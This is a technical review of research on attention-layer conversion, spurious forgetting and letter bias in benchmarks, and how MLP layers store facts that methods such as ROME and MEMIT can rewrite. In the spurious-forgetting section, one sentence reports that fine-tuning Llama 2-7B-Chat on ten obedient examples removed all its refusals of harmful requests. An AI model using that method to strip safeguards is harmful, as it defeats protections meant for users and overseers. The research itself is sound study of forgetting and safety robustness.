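Some conversions change only part of the attention mechanism. Many models record the order of tokens by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. DroPE, a method from late 2025, removes this rotation from a pretrained model and then trains the model briefly at its original context length.

HALO makes a similar change, removing the rotation from the attention layers it keeps but using it in its new recurrent layers. On short tests, the converted Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.9% without the rotation in attention and 55.8% with it. At finding a planted fact in a 128K-token text, it scored 79.9% without the rotation and 19.7% with it.

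Removing the rotation changes only how queries and keys are compared. The MLP layers and even $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay the same. This change would be a good test of whether attention can adapt alone, but Chen and colleagues did not compare frozen and trained MLP layers after making it.

Another option is to run some of the middle blocks more than once, which gives the model more computation for each token without adding weights. Shapiro made this change to Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained every weight in 12 of its 24 blocks. Those blocks hold about 179 million weights, of which 157 million are in MLP layers. The model then answered 3,962 of the 5,197 ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 3,976 for the original. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance.

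Training on a second task did damage the model's earlier abilities, whether all the weights in the blocks could change or only LoRA corrections could. The earlier result shows that a model can keep its score on school science questions while a large share of its MLP weights train. The damage from the second task suggests that what the model trains on can matter more than how freely its weights can change. Shapiro's LoRA corrections included the MLP matrices, so the comparison can't show whether training attention alone would have prevented the damage.

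### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the new attention works when full training begins. As long as imperfect attention changes the input of a frozen MLP layer $M$ from $z$ to $z'$, the layer gives the wrong output. Training the layer can turn $M$ into a new function $M'$ that gives roughly the old output for the changed input, so that $M'(z') \approx M(z)$.

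Early in a conversion, $z'$ is far from $z$ and keeps changing as the attention improves. An MLP layer that adapts to $z'$ at this stage is fitting errors that will soon disappear, and may lose useful behavior in the process. Later, the remaining errors are smaller and steadier, so adapting to them makes more sense. This is consistent with *The Mamba in the Llama*, where freezing at the start helped, and with the Qwen3-0.6B conversion, where freezing late did harm.

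Training the MLP layers can't recover information that the new attention doesn't pass on. If two texts need different answers but the new attention produces the same $z'$ for both, no function $M'$ can give the right output for each. Hauzenberger and colleagues converted an instruction-tuned Llama model with every weight trainable. The converted model found a planted fact in a 16K-token text only 2.4% of the time, while the original always found it. Lost information may be the reason, but the training texts were short, so the researchers can't tell whether the fixed-size summary or the lack of long examples caused the failures.

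The size of the change also matters. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, with copied starting weights, training the MLP layers raised the loss by 3.0 nats when no attention layers remained and by 1.5 nats when half remained. Shapiro's looped model kept all its original attention and lost almost nothing on ARC-Easy. Size can't be the only factor, because the Qwen3-0.6B conversion replaced three-quarters of the attention layers and still did better with trainable MLP layers.

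A poorly chosen learning rate can have a larger effect than freezing. When Chen and colleagues varied the maximum learning rate during end-to-end distillation, the average on short tests changed by up to 20 points:

| Maximum learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0.00003 | 55.5% |
| 0.0001 | 56.4% |
| 0.0003 | 46.0% |
| 0.001 | 36.8% |

Full and partial training may well work best at different learning rates. A study that uses the same rate for both could therefore accidentally favor one. Kostelec and colleagues kept their settings the same when they froze the MLP layers, so part of their 6.6-point gap may come from the choice of learning rate.

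A larger token budget seems to favor full training. The gap in the Qwen3-0.6B experiment grew between 250 and 500 million tokens, then changed little. Jet-Nemotron also unfroze the MLP layers for its longest stage of training, though it didn't test keeping them frozen. Freezing these layers limits the damage a short run can do, but a longer run has enough data to adjust them usefully.

The training loss also affects how much drift freezing can prevent, because plain next-token training doesn't penalize the student for moving away from the teacher. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that the student drifted from its teacher without a KL term, while the small term they chose kept all three of their versions about equally close.

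In the Qwen3-0.6B conversion, the model averaged 42.4% on ten tests after distillation on 500 million tokens of instruction data, and 30.3% after next-token training on the same data. The MLP layers were trainable in both runs. In an earlier version of that model, adding the next-token loss at a weight of only 0.01 lowered the C-Eval score from 35.7% to 27.3%. Hauzenberger's group, however, got worse results from distillation alone than from a loss that was mostly next-token prediction. The two groups used different models, data and measures of success, so either difference could have come from something other than the loss.

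The loss is also a poor explanation for why the two studies disagree about freezing. *The Mamba in the Llama* weighted next-token prediction and KL divergence at 1 to 0.1, almost the same ratio that Hauzenberger's group used. A more likely reason is that *The Mamba in the Llama* trained the model end to end from the start, while Hauzenberger's group first aligned each new layer with the one it replaced.

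In the Qwen3-0.6B conversion, the choice of training text had a much larger effect than freezing the MLP layers. Kostelec and colleagues tried six instruction datasets with the same number of tokens. On the five tests reported for both the dataset and freezing experiments, the average ranged from 28.2% with a Chinese instruction set to 48.8% with answers written by Qwen3 models. Freezing the MLP layers lowered the same average by 3.2 points. Training on text that resembles the teacher's own output requires fewer changes to the model, so the MLP layers are less likely to lose what they stored.

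A close match to the model's original training data isn't always necessary, though. Hauzenberger's group converted Olmo3-7B using part of its original training data, and Llama 3.1 8B using another model's data. Olmo's average on six tests of language and knowledge fell from 69.0% to 68.7%, while Llama's rose from 74.0% to 74.4%. On MBPP, a programming test, Olmo lost 13.8 points and Llama lost 5.6, even though Olmo had matching data and four times as many tokens of end-to-end training.

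## When a benchmark score falls, has the knowledge gone?

Often most of the knowledge is still there. In several experiments, a model lost a large part of its score and then regained much of it through training that is unlikely to have taught it the answers. The recovery was usually incomplete, so some knowledge may have been lost, but a lower score can't show how much.

### A model stuck on "A"

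Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Kimi Delta Attention, the same linear attention that Kostelec and colleagues used. After aligning the new layers one by one, Bao trained them together with the MLP layers to match the original model's predictions on 57 million tokens of ordinary text. The converted model's perplexity was 18.9, close to the original's 16.6. But it scored 28.8% on C-Eval, where the original scored about 50.5% and guessing gives 25%. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would put the share of questions answered from knowledge at 34% before the conversion and 5% after.

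To find out what had gone wrong, Bao generated 161 multiple-choice questions from the training text and asked each one four times, moving the options round by one place each time. The ARC question about which element makes up most of the air shows how the test works:

| Options A, B, C, D | Right letter | Model that knows the answer | Model that believes it is oxygen | Model stuck on "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
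| carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, argon | B | B | C | A |
| nitrogen, oxygen, argon, carbon | A | A | B | A |
| oxygen, argon, carbon, nitrogen | D | D | A | A |
| argon, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen | C | C | D | A |
| **Correct** | | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The converted model answered "A" 81% of the time. It gave the same letter in all four orders of the answer choices on 106 of the 161 questions, whereas a model picking letters at random would do so on only two or three.

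A model that gives the same letter for all four versions of a question gets exactly one right. Those 106 questions therefore account for 106 correct answers out of 424. The model's overall accuracy was 36.2%, so it must have answered about 58% of the remaining versions correctly, compared with the original model's 66.5% on the full set. The questions on which it changed its letter may have been easier, but it clearly hadn't lost all its knowledge.

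Sticking to one letter doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, because a model that lacked it might also default to "A". The repair is better evidence. Bao combined 6,250 new questions that the original model answered correctly in every order with 3,000 poetry exercises and 3,000 translation exercises. The converted model then trained for 1,000 steps to match the original's probabilities, with the loss computed only on the answers.

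| Measure | Original | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 50.5% | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy on the rotated questions | 66.5% | 36.2% | 53.7% |
| Questions right in all four orders | not given | 7 | 47 |
| Questions with the same letter in all four | not given | 106 | 47 |
| Share of "A" answers | not given | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Average margin, in nats | +0.995 | −0.117 | +0.233 |
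| Perplexity | 16.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

The margin is

$$m = \log p(\text{right letter}) - \max_{\text{wrong letters}} \log p(\text{letter})$$

so a positive value means that the model prefers the right letter. Before the repair, the right letter was on average slightly less probable than the strongest wrong one.

The repair closed more than half of the gap on C-Eval. Extra training alone doesn't explain this. When Bao instead continued training from the same checkpoint on ordinary text for 1,000 steps, C-Eval reached only 28.7%, or 30.5% at the higher temperature that the repair also used. The repair questions didn't overlap with C-Eval, and 6,250 questions are unlikely to have taught the model much of what such a broad exam covers. Perplexity got worse as C-Eval improved, so it was a poor measure of what the conversion had damaged.

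Bao doesn't rule out some loss of knowledge. The repaired model still scored about 9 points below the original, and it still failed some poetry and translation questions that the original answered correctly. Bao never scored the answers without their multiple-choice letters, which would have tested knowledge more directly. The study covers only one small model and one training run. Bao also used the same C-Eval questions repeatedly to choose between checkpoints, which may have raised the final scores a little.

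A wrong answer in the right format is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) treats it as stronger evidence, calling it "essential" forgetting to distinguish it from "superficial" forgetting, in which a model answers in the wrong format. For example, a model trained to locate objects might answer a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box. Such format errors explain results such as the 2.95% that their fully fine-tuned model scored on ScienceQA after eight tasks, far below what guessing would give. Chen and colleagues are right that format errors have to be fixed before anyone can measure the loss of knowledge. But their definition would count the wrong answers from Bao's model as essential forgetting, because it replied with a valid letter, even though the repair brought many of the correct answers back.

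### Ranking answers and writing them

The scoring method can also hide a large loss of ability. In likelihood scoring, the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and a program checks it.

Kostelec and colleagues compared the two methods on QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a recurrent model that another group distilled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the likelihood scores from that group's paper and measured the generation scores themselves. In HellaSwag, one of the tests, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

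| Test | Likelihood: original | Likelihood: student | Generation: original | Generation: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |

On average, the student was 0.2 points behind its teacher under likelihood scoring and 20.8 points behind when it had to write its answers. On GSM8K, where it had to write out its working, it scored 17.4%, compared with the teacher's 90.2%.

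The student still ranked the right answers highly, so missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the 20.8 points. But the two methods probably differ in more than scoring. The teacher's score on ARC-Challenge rose by 33 points from one to the other, which suggests that they also present the questions to the model in different forms.

Likelihood scores can hide the effect of freezing weights too. When Kostelec's group froze the original attention layers during instruction training, generation scores rose by about 5 points, but likelihood scores rose by only about half a point. In another run, a student trained on plain next-token prediction slightly beat its teacher on HellaSwag under likelihood scoring (48.0% against 47.3%), but when the models had to generate their answers, the student scored 21.9% and the teacher 39.0%. According to Bao, Kostelec's group also found that a student trained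 this way chose "A" on 79.5% of HellaSwag questions.

Likelihood scoring isn't always the more forgiving method. Bao found the preference for "A" by comparing the likelihoods of the four letters. Scoring the text of each answer might have given a different result.

### Captions that turned into counts

The bias towards numbers that Zhu and colleagues found after training LLaVA-OneVision on counting is another way for a model to seem to forget. Their probe for it uses 100 ordinary pictures and a set $C$ of 38 number tokens, including digits and words such as "two" and "twenty". The model writes a caption $\hat y$ for each picture $I$, and the probe computes

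$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{I}\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat y|}\max_{v \in C}\; p(v \mid \hat y_{<j}, I)$$

At each position $j$ in the caption, it takes the probability of the most likely number token, then averages these probabilities over all positions in the caption and over all the pictures.

Across checkpoints and training methods, this number bias had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, so models with a stronger number bias had generally lost more on the held-out tests. The correlation probably overstates the independent evidence, because many of the checkpoints come from the same few training runs, and in runs that forget, both quantities rise as training goes on.

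The captions make the cause easier to see. The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After its MLP layers were trained on counting, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." After further training on medical images, it described the boots normally again.

Test scores recovered in the same way. The table tracks scores, in percent, on the first three tasks in the sequence (birds, counting and medical images).

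| Model and weights trained | Test | Start | After birds | After counting | After medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, whole language model | Held-out average | 76.4 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, whole language model | ScienceQA | 95.9 | 94.8 | 83.6 | 94.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MLP | Held-out average | 76.4 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, attention projections | Held-out average | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
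| LLaVA-NeXT, whole language model | ScienceQA | 73.2 | 65.5 | 24.3 | 70.8 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, the ScienceQA score fell to 24.3% and then rose by 46.5 points when the model trained on pathology images. The model can't have relearned that much school science from those images, so it must have kept most of the knowledge through the counting task. In LLaVA-OneVision, the bias towards numbers also fell during the medical training, which supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

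The scores recovered only partly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a bias introduced by the medical training prevented a full recovery. Some real loss of knowledge would leave the same gap, and the number probe doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

The last four or five of the 28 blocks produced most of the change in token scores, mainly through their MLP layers. When the researchers froze the last five blocks and trained the other 23, the model learned about as much as when they trained the whole language model, and it forgot much less. Most of the MLP layers could still change in that run, so the forgetting seems to have come more from changes in how the final blocks turned the model's internal state into words than from damage to facts throughout the MLP layers.

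### Facts that survive when recall collapses

Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

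To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model at different points in this training, briefly trained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. One imaginary person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and one from the end of training scored 96%. Comparing the 96% with the earlier 10% understates the recovery, because the 10% required only the first token of an answer to be right, while the 96% required the whole answer.

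This is what Zheng and colleagues mean by spurious forgetting. They found something similar in a safety test. After training on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, Llama 2-7B-Chat went from refusing 100% of harmful requests to refusing none. Training it on ten refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%.

Freezing the lowest layers, including their attention weights and the input embeddings, raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Oddly, Zheng's group reduced forgetting by freezing the bottom of the network, while Zhu's did so by freezing the top. The two results may be compatible, because a change in the lower layers can build up as it passes through the higher ones, but the tasks and models were also very different.

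Palit and colleagues measured how much of such a collapse comes from a change that all the old facts share. For an old fact $a$, let $z_a(0)$ be the model's token scores before fine-tuning and $z_a(t)$ its scores after $t$ steps. They split the change into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all old facts of the same type, such as people's home towns, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change specific to each fact. If the new facts all have answers from one group of cities, $c(t)$ raises the scores of those cities for everyone, including people from elsewhere. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse entirely and left only a slow decline, which came from the changes specific to each fact.

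They used a similar correction in the pretrained language model OLMo 2 1B. The model regained old facts when they removed the single largest direction from each weight update, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Without this correction, recall partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall kept falling, but removing the largest direction still restored most of it. A model can therefore still have the facts even if its score never recovers during training.

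Freezing the MLP layers doesn't rule out this kind of forgetting. The small transformer had no MLP layers, and the shared change came mainly from its value and output matrices, which attention-only tuning trains. A version with MLP layers went through the same collapse and recovery.

### What does a steady score prove about attention-only tuning?

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model's stored facts are intact. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question about air gives nitrogen a probability of 91% and each of the other three elements 3%. If fine-tuning lowers nitrogen to 40% and raises the others to 20% each, the model still chooses the right answer, so its score stays the same. But it has lost most of its preference for that answer, and it might fail if it had to name the element without seeing the options.

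A lower score after MLP training also doesn't prove that the training erased facts. Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model on counting, so every MLP matrix could change. Most of the lost ScienceQA score came back after the next task, so freezing the MLP layers can't have been necessary to keep that knowledge in the model.

Several measurements could help separate stored facts from lost ones:

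| Measurement | Sign that the fact is still stored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the answer options | The model follows the right answer to its new letter | A model that sticks to one letter may or may not know the answer |
| Ask for the answer in the model's own words, with several wordings | At least one wording brings out the right answer | Failure may mean only that no one found the right wording |
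| Retrain briefly on some old facts and test others | The untrained facts return quickly | The two sets must not share information |
| Train a small classifier (a probe) on the residual stream | It can read off the right answer | The classifier may learn the facts itself |
| Remove the change that all old facts share | Recall returns | It misses damage specific to each fact |

The retraining test and the probe both need a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. If that model does equally well after the same treatment, the result reflects how easy the facts are to learn or guess and is not evidence that they survived. The probe must also be tested on facts outside its own training data. A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains the answer, but not that the model can use it.

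Of these, Zheng and colleagues' retraining test would be the most informative for attention-only tuning, but Zhu and colleagues didn't run it. Researchers could add it to a matched comparison of attention and MLP training by retraining both copies of the model on half of the old facts and testing them on the other half. If the MLP-trained copy regained as many facts as the attention-only copy, freezing the MLP layers would have protected only the model's access to its facts. A lasting gap between the copies would suggest that training the MLP layers had erased some facts.

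## What is the evidence that MLP layers store facts?

Researchers can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. Switching off a model's early MLP layers removes most of the information about a subject that its internal state would normally contain. These results are good evidence that MLP layers can hold facts and play a large part in recalling them, but they don't rule out that attention holds facts too.

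Most of this evidence comes from studies done between 2020 and 2023 on models that are now old and small, such as BERT, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly found a similar pattern in newer models, though recalling a fact depended on many layers and sometimes on attention.

Storage is a property of weights, but most of the experiments measure activations, the numbers a model computes from its weights as it reads a particular text. The experiments fall into four types:

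| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Find activations that rise when a text mentions a fact | The layer responds to the fact | Whether the model uses that response |
| Ablation | Switch off a component and test recall | Recall depends on the component | Whether it stores the fact or only prepares the input for another component |
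| Restoration | Damage the input, then put back one internal state | That state carries information that helps produce the answer | Which weights supplied the information |
| Editing | Change weights so that the model gives a different answer | Those weights can determine the answer | Whether the original fact was stored there |

### The MLP layer as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) rewrote the original two-matrix MLP layer as a sum over its inner units:

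$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are row $i$ of the matrices $K$ and $V$, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each unit compares the input with its key $k_i$. The better the match, the more of its value $v_i$ it adds to the residual stream. For example, one unit's key might match text about the capital of France, and its value might raise the score of "Paris". These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. In the gated layers of newer models, the gate and up matrices together act as the keys, and the rows of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ are the values.

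This rewriting is exact, so it applies even to an MLP layer with random weights. To find out what the trained keys respond to, the researchers examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

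In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories", human annotators looked for patterns in the training passages that most strongly activated each of a sample of keys, which are vectors in an MLP layer's first weight matrix. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features such as a shared last word, while those in higher layers more often responded to topics.

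To see what the values do, the researchers multiplied each one by the output embedding, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-scoring word matched the next word in the passage that most activated its key. In layers 1 to 10, the words almost never matched. In later layers, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, or roughly 140 units in a layer, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

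Many of the patterns were not facts. For example, one value favored the word "part", and its key activated on phrases such as "owing in large part". A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word did not match the top word of any single unit. If facts are stored this way, many units probably contribute to each fact.

Finding a recognizable pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared MLP units in newer models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler features. In one test, a language model described what activated each unit or feature, then used the description to predict where else that unit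 or feature would be active.

| Source of the features | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP units | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| MLP units with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The MLP units scored close to the autoencoders, but units with random weights, which store no facts, scored only a little lower. A person inspected 50 features from each source in Gemma and found a clear pattern in 14 of the MLP units and 15 of the autoencoder features. Ye and colleagues also tried to change one attribute of a subject, such as Japan's capital, by altering the features, but this worked about 1% of the time or less with either method.

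### Finding and changing "knowledge neurons"

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind particular facts. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP unit they calculated an attribution score

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

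where $\bar w_i$ is the unit's normal activation and $P(\alpha\bar w_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when they scale that activation by $\alpha$. The integral adds up the effect on the answer as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. In practice they approximated it in 20 steps.

They did this for several wordings of each fact. For each wording, they selected the units that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the units selected for most of the wordings. This should remove units that respond to a word like "capital" in one wording and leave those tied to the fact itself.

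The method found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The researchers adjusted their cutoff until the average fell between two and five, so this number doesn't mean that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, so some of them may represent the relation rather than a particular fact.

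Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. In a similar number of units chosen only because they were highly active, zeroing the activations lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

The suppression result is partly built into the method. As defined, the attribution integral for a unit equals the drop in the answer's probability when that unit alone is set to zero, so the method selects units whose removal lowers that probability. A test on web text is more independent. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject.

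Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each neuron's value and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The model then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never worked. These experiments show that a few MLP units can influence the model's answer about a fact. But Dai and colleagues didn't look for similar units in attention, so the experiments can't show that MLP layers matter more than attention.

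### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared MLP and attention layers directly, using a method called causal tracing. To trace how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they run it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally. The researchers record all its internal states and the probability of "Seattle".
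2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded state, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The indirect effect of a state is

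$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\mathrm{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If noise lowered the probability from 80% to 5% and restoring one state raised it to 45%, that state's indirect effect would be 40 points, just over half of the drop.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token ("Needle" here) in layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points. The researchers also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, over several neighboring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

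The researchers also tested whether the restored information had to pass through MLP layers. They restored a state at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no such difference. The middle MLP layers must therefore do something to the subject's vector that the model needs for its answer.

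That step could be looking up Seattle, or combining "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of the landmark, with the city supplied elsewhere. Tracing can't distinguish these possibilities, because the noise removes the subject's identity along with every fact about it.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues next changed the weights, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. In this version, a key $k$ is the vector of all the layer's unit activations, and the value is the layer's whole output, $v = Wk$. Vectors here are columns, so $W$ is the transpose of $V$ in the earlier formula.

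To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first finds the key $k_*$. It averages the activations at the subject's last token over a set of texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. Finally, the method changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

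$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{\top}$$

The sum in $C$ runs over the keys of existing memories, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. $\hat W$ is the matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ with the smallest total squared change to the existing outputs.

Here is a small example with two-entry vectors. The first entry of an output stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The memory already holds four Seattle landmarks, all with the key $(1,0)$, and one unrelated subject with the key $(0,1)$. The Space Needle's key is $(1,1)$:

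$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $Wk_* = (1,0)$, which means Seattle. The output has to change by $v_* - Wk_* = (-1,1)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its dot product with $k_*$ is 1.25, $\Lambda = (-0.8, 0.8)$. The new matrix is

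$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Four Seattle landmarks | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) |

The edited layer now places the Space Needle in Paris and still places the other landmarks in Seattle, but the edit has also moved the unrelated subject towards Paris. This is because the formula makes a smaller change along the direction that four memories share and a larger one along the direction that only one uses. The total squared error is 1.6, compared with 2.5 if we had ignored $C$ and treated both directions alike. A real layer has thousands of units, so it is much easier to find a direction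 that few other memories use.

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows results on GPT-2 XL, in percent, after inserting one statement at a time. "Success" is how often the model prefers the new answer to the true one, and "rewording" is the same measure for other phrasings of the statement. "Specificity" is how often the model still prefers the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

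| Method | Success | Rewording | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed the chosen fact almost every time and barely affected similar subjects. On GPT-J, it scored 99.9% on the edited statements, 99.1% on paraphrases of them and 78.9% on prompts about similar subjects. The edits also affected text that didn't resemble the inserted statement. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing where the model says the Space Needle is doesn't change which landmark it says is in Seattle.

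Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly the site found by tracing. But later work showed that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

ROME shows that one MLP matrix can hold a fact in a form that the model uses in many contexts, but not that the same matrix held the original fact. The method searches for any MLP output that makes the model produce "Paris", so the edit may override an association with Seattle that is stored in other layers.

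### Thousands of facts with MEMIT

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many facts at once. MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and the outputs they should produce in $M_1$. It then changes a layer's second matrix, now called $W_0$, by

$$\Delta = (M_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

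where $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old memories. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new fact to fit exactly. It balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-entry example, with $C_0 = C$, it would move the Space Needle's output five-ninths of the way from Seattle to Paris, giving about $(0.44, 0.56)$.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where MLP layers mattered most in tracing. Layer 3 supplies one-sixth of the change needed, layer 4 supplies one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

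The table shows the results of inserting 10,000 CounterFact statements, in percent.

| Model and method | Success | Rewording | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

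The three ROME scores are all near 50%, as expected if the model is so badly damaged that it picks between the true and false answers at random. MEMIT inserted nearly all the facts, although specificity on GPT-J fell by about 10 points. Six MLP layers can evidently take in thousands of new associations without losing most of the old ones.

Inserting many facts into MLP layers with MEMIT depends on adding them all at once. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert facts into GPT-J one after another, the model gradually got worse, then forgot catastrophically after about 1,400 edits.

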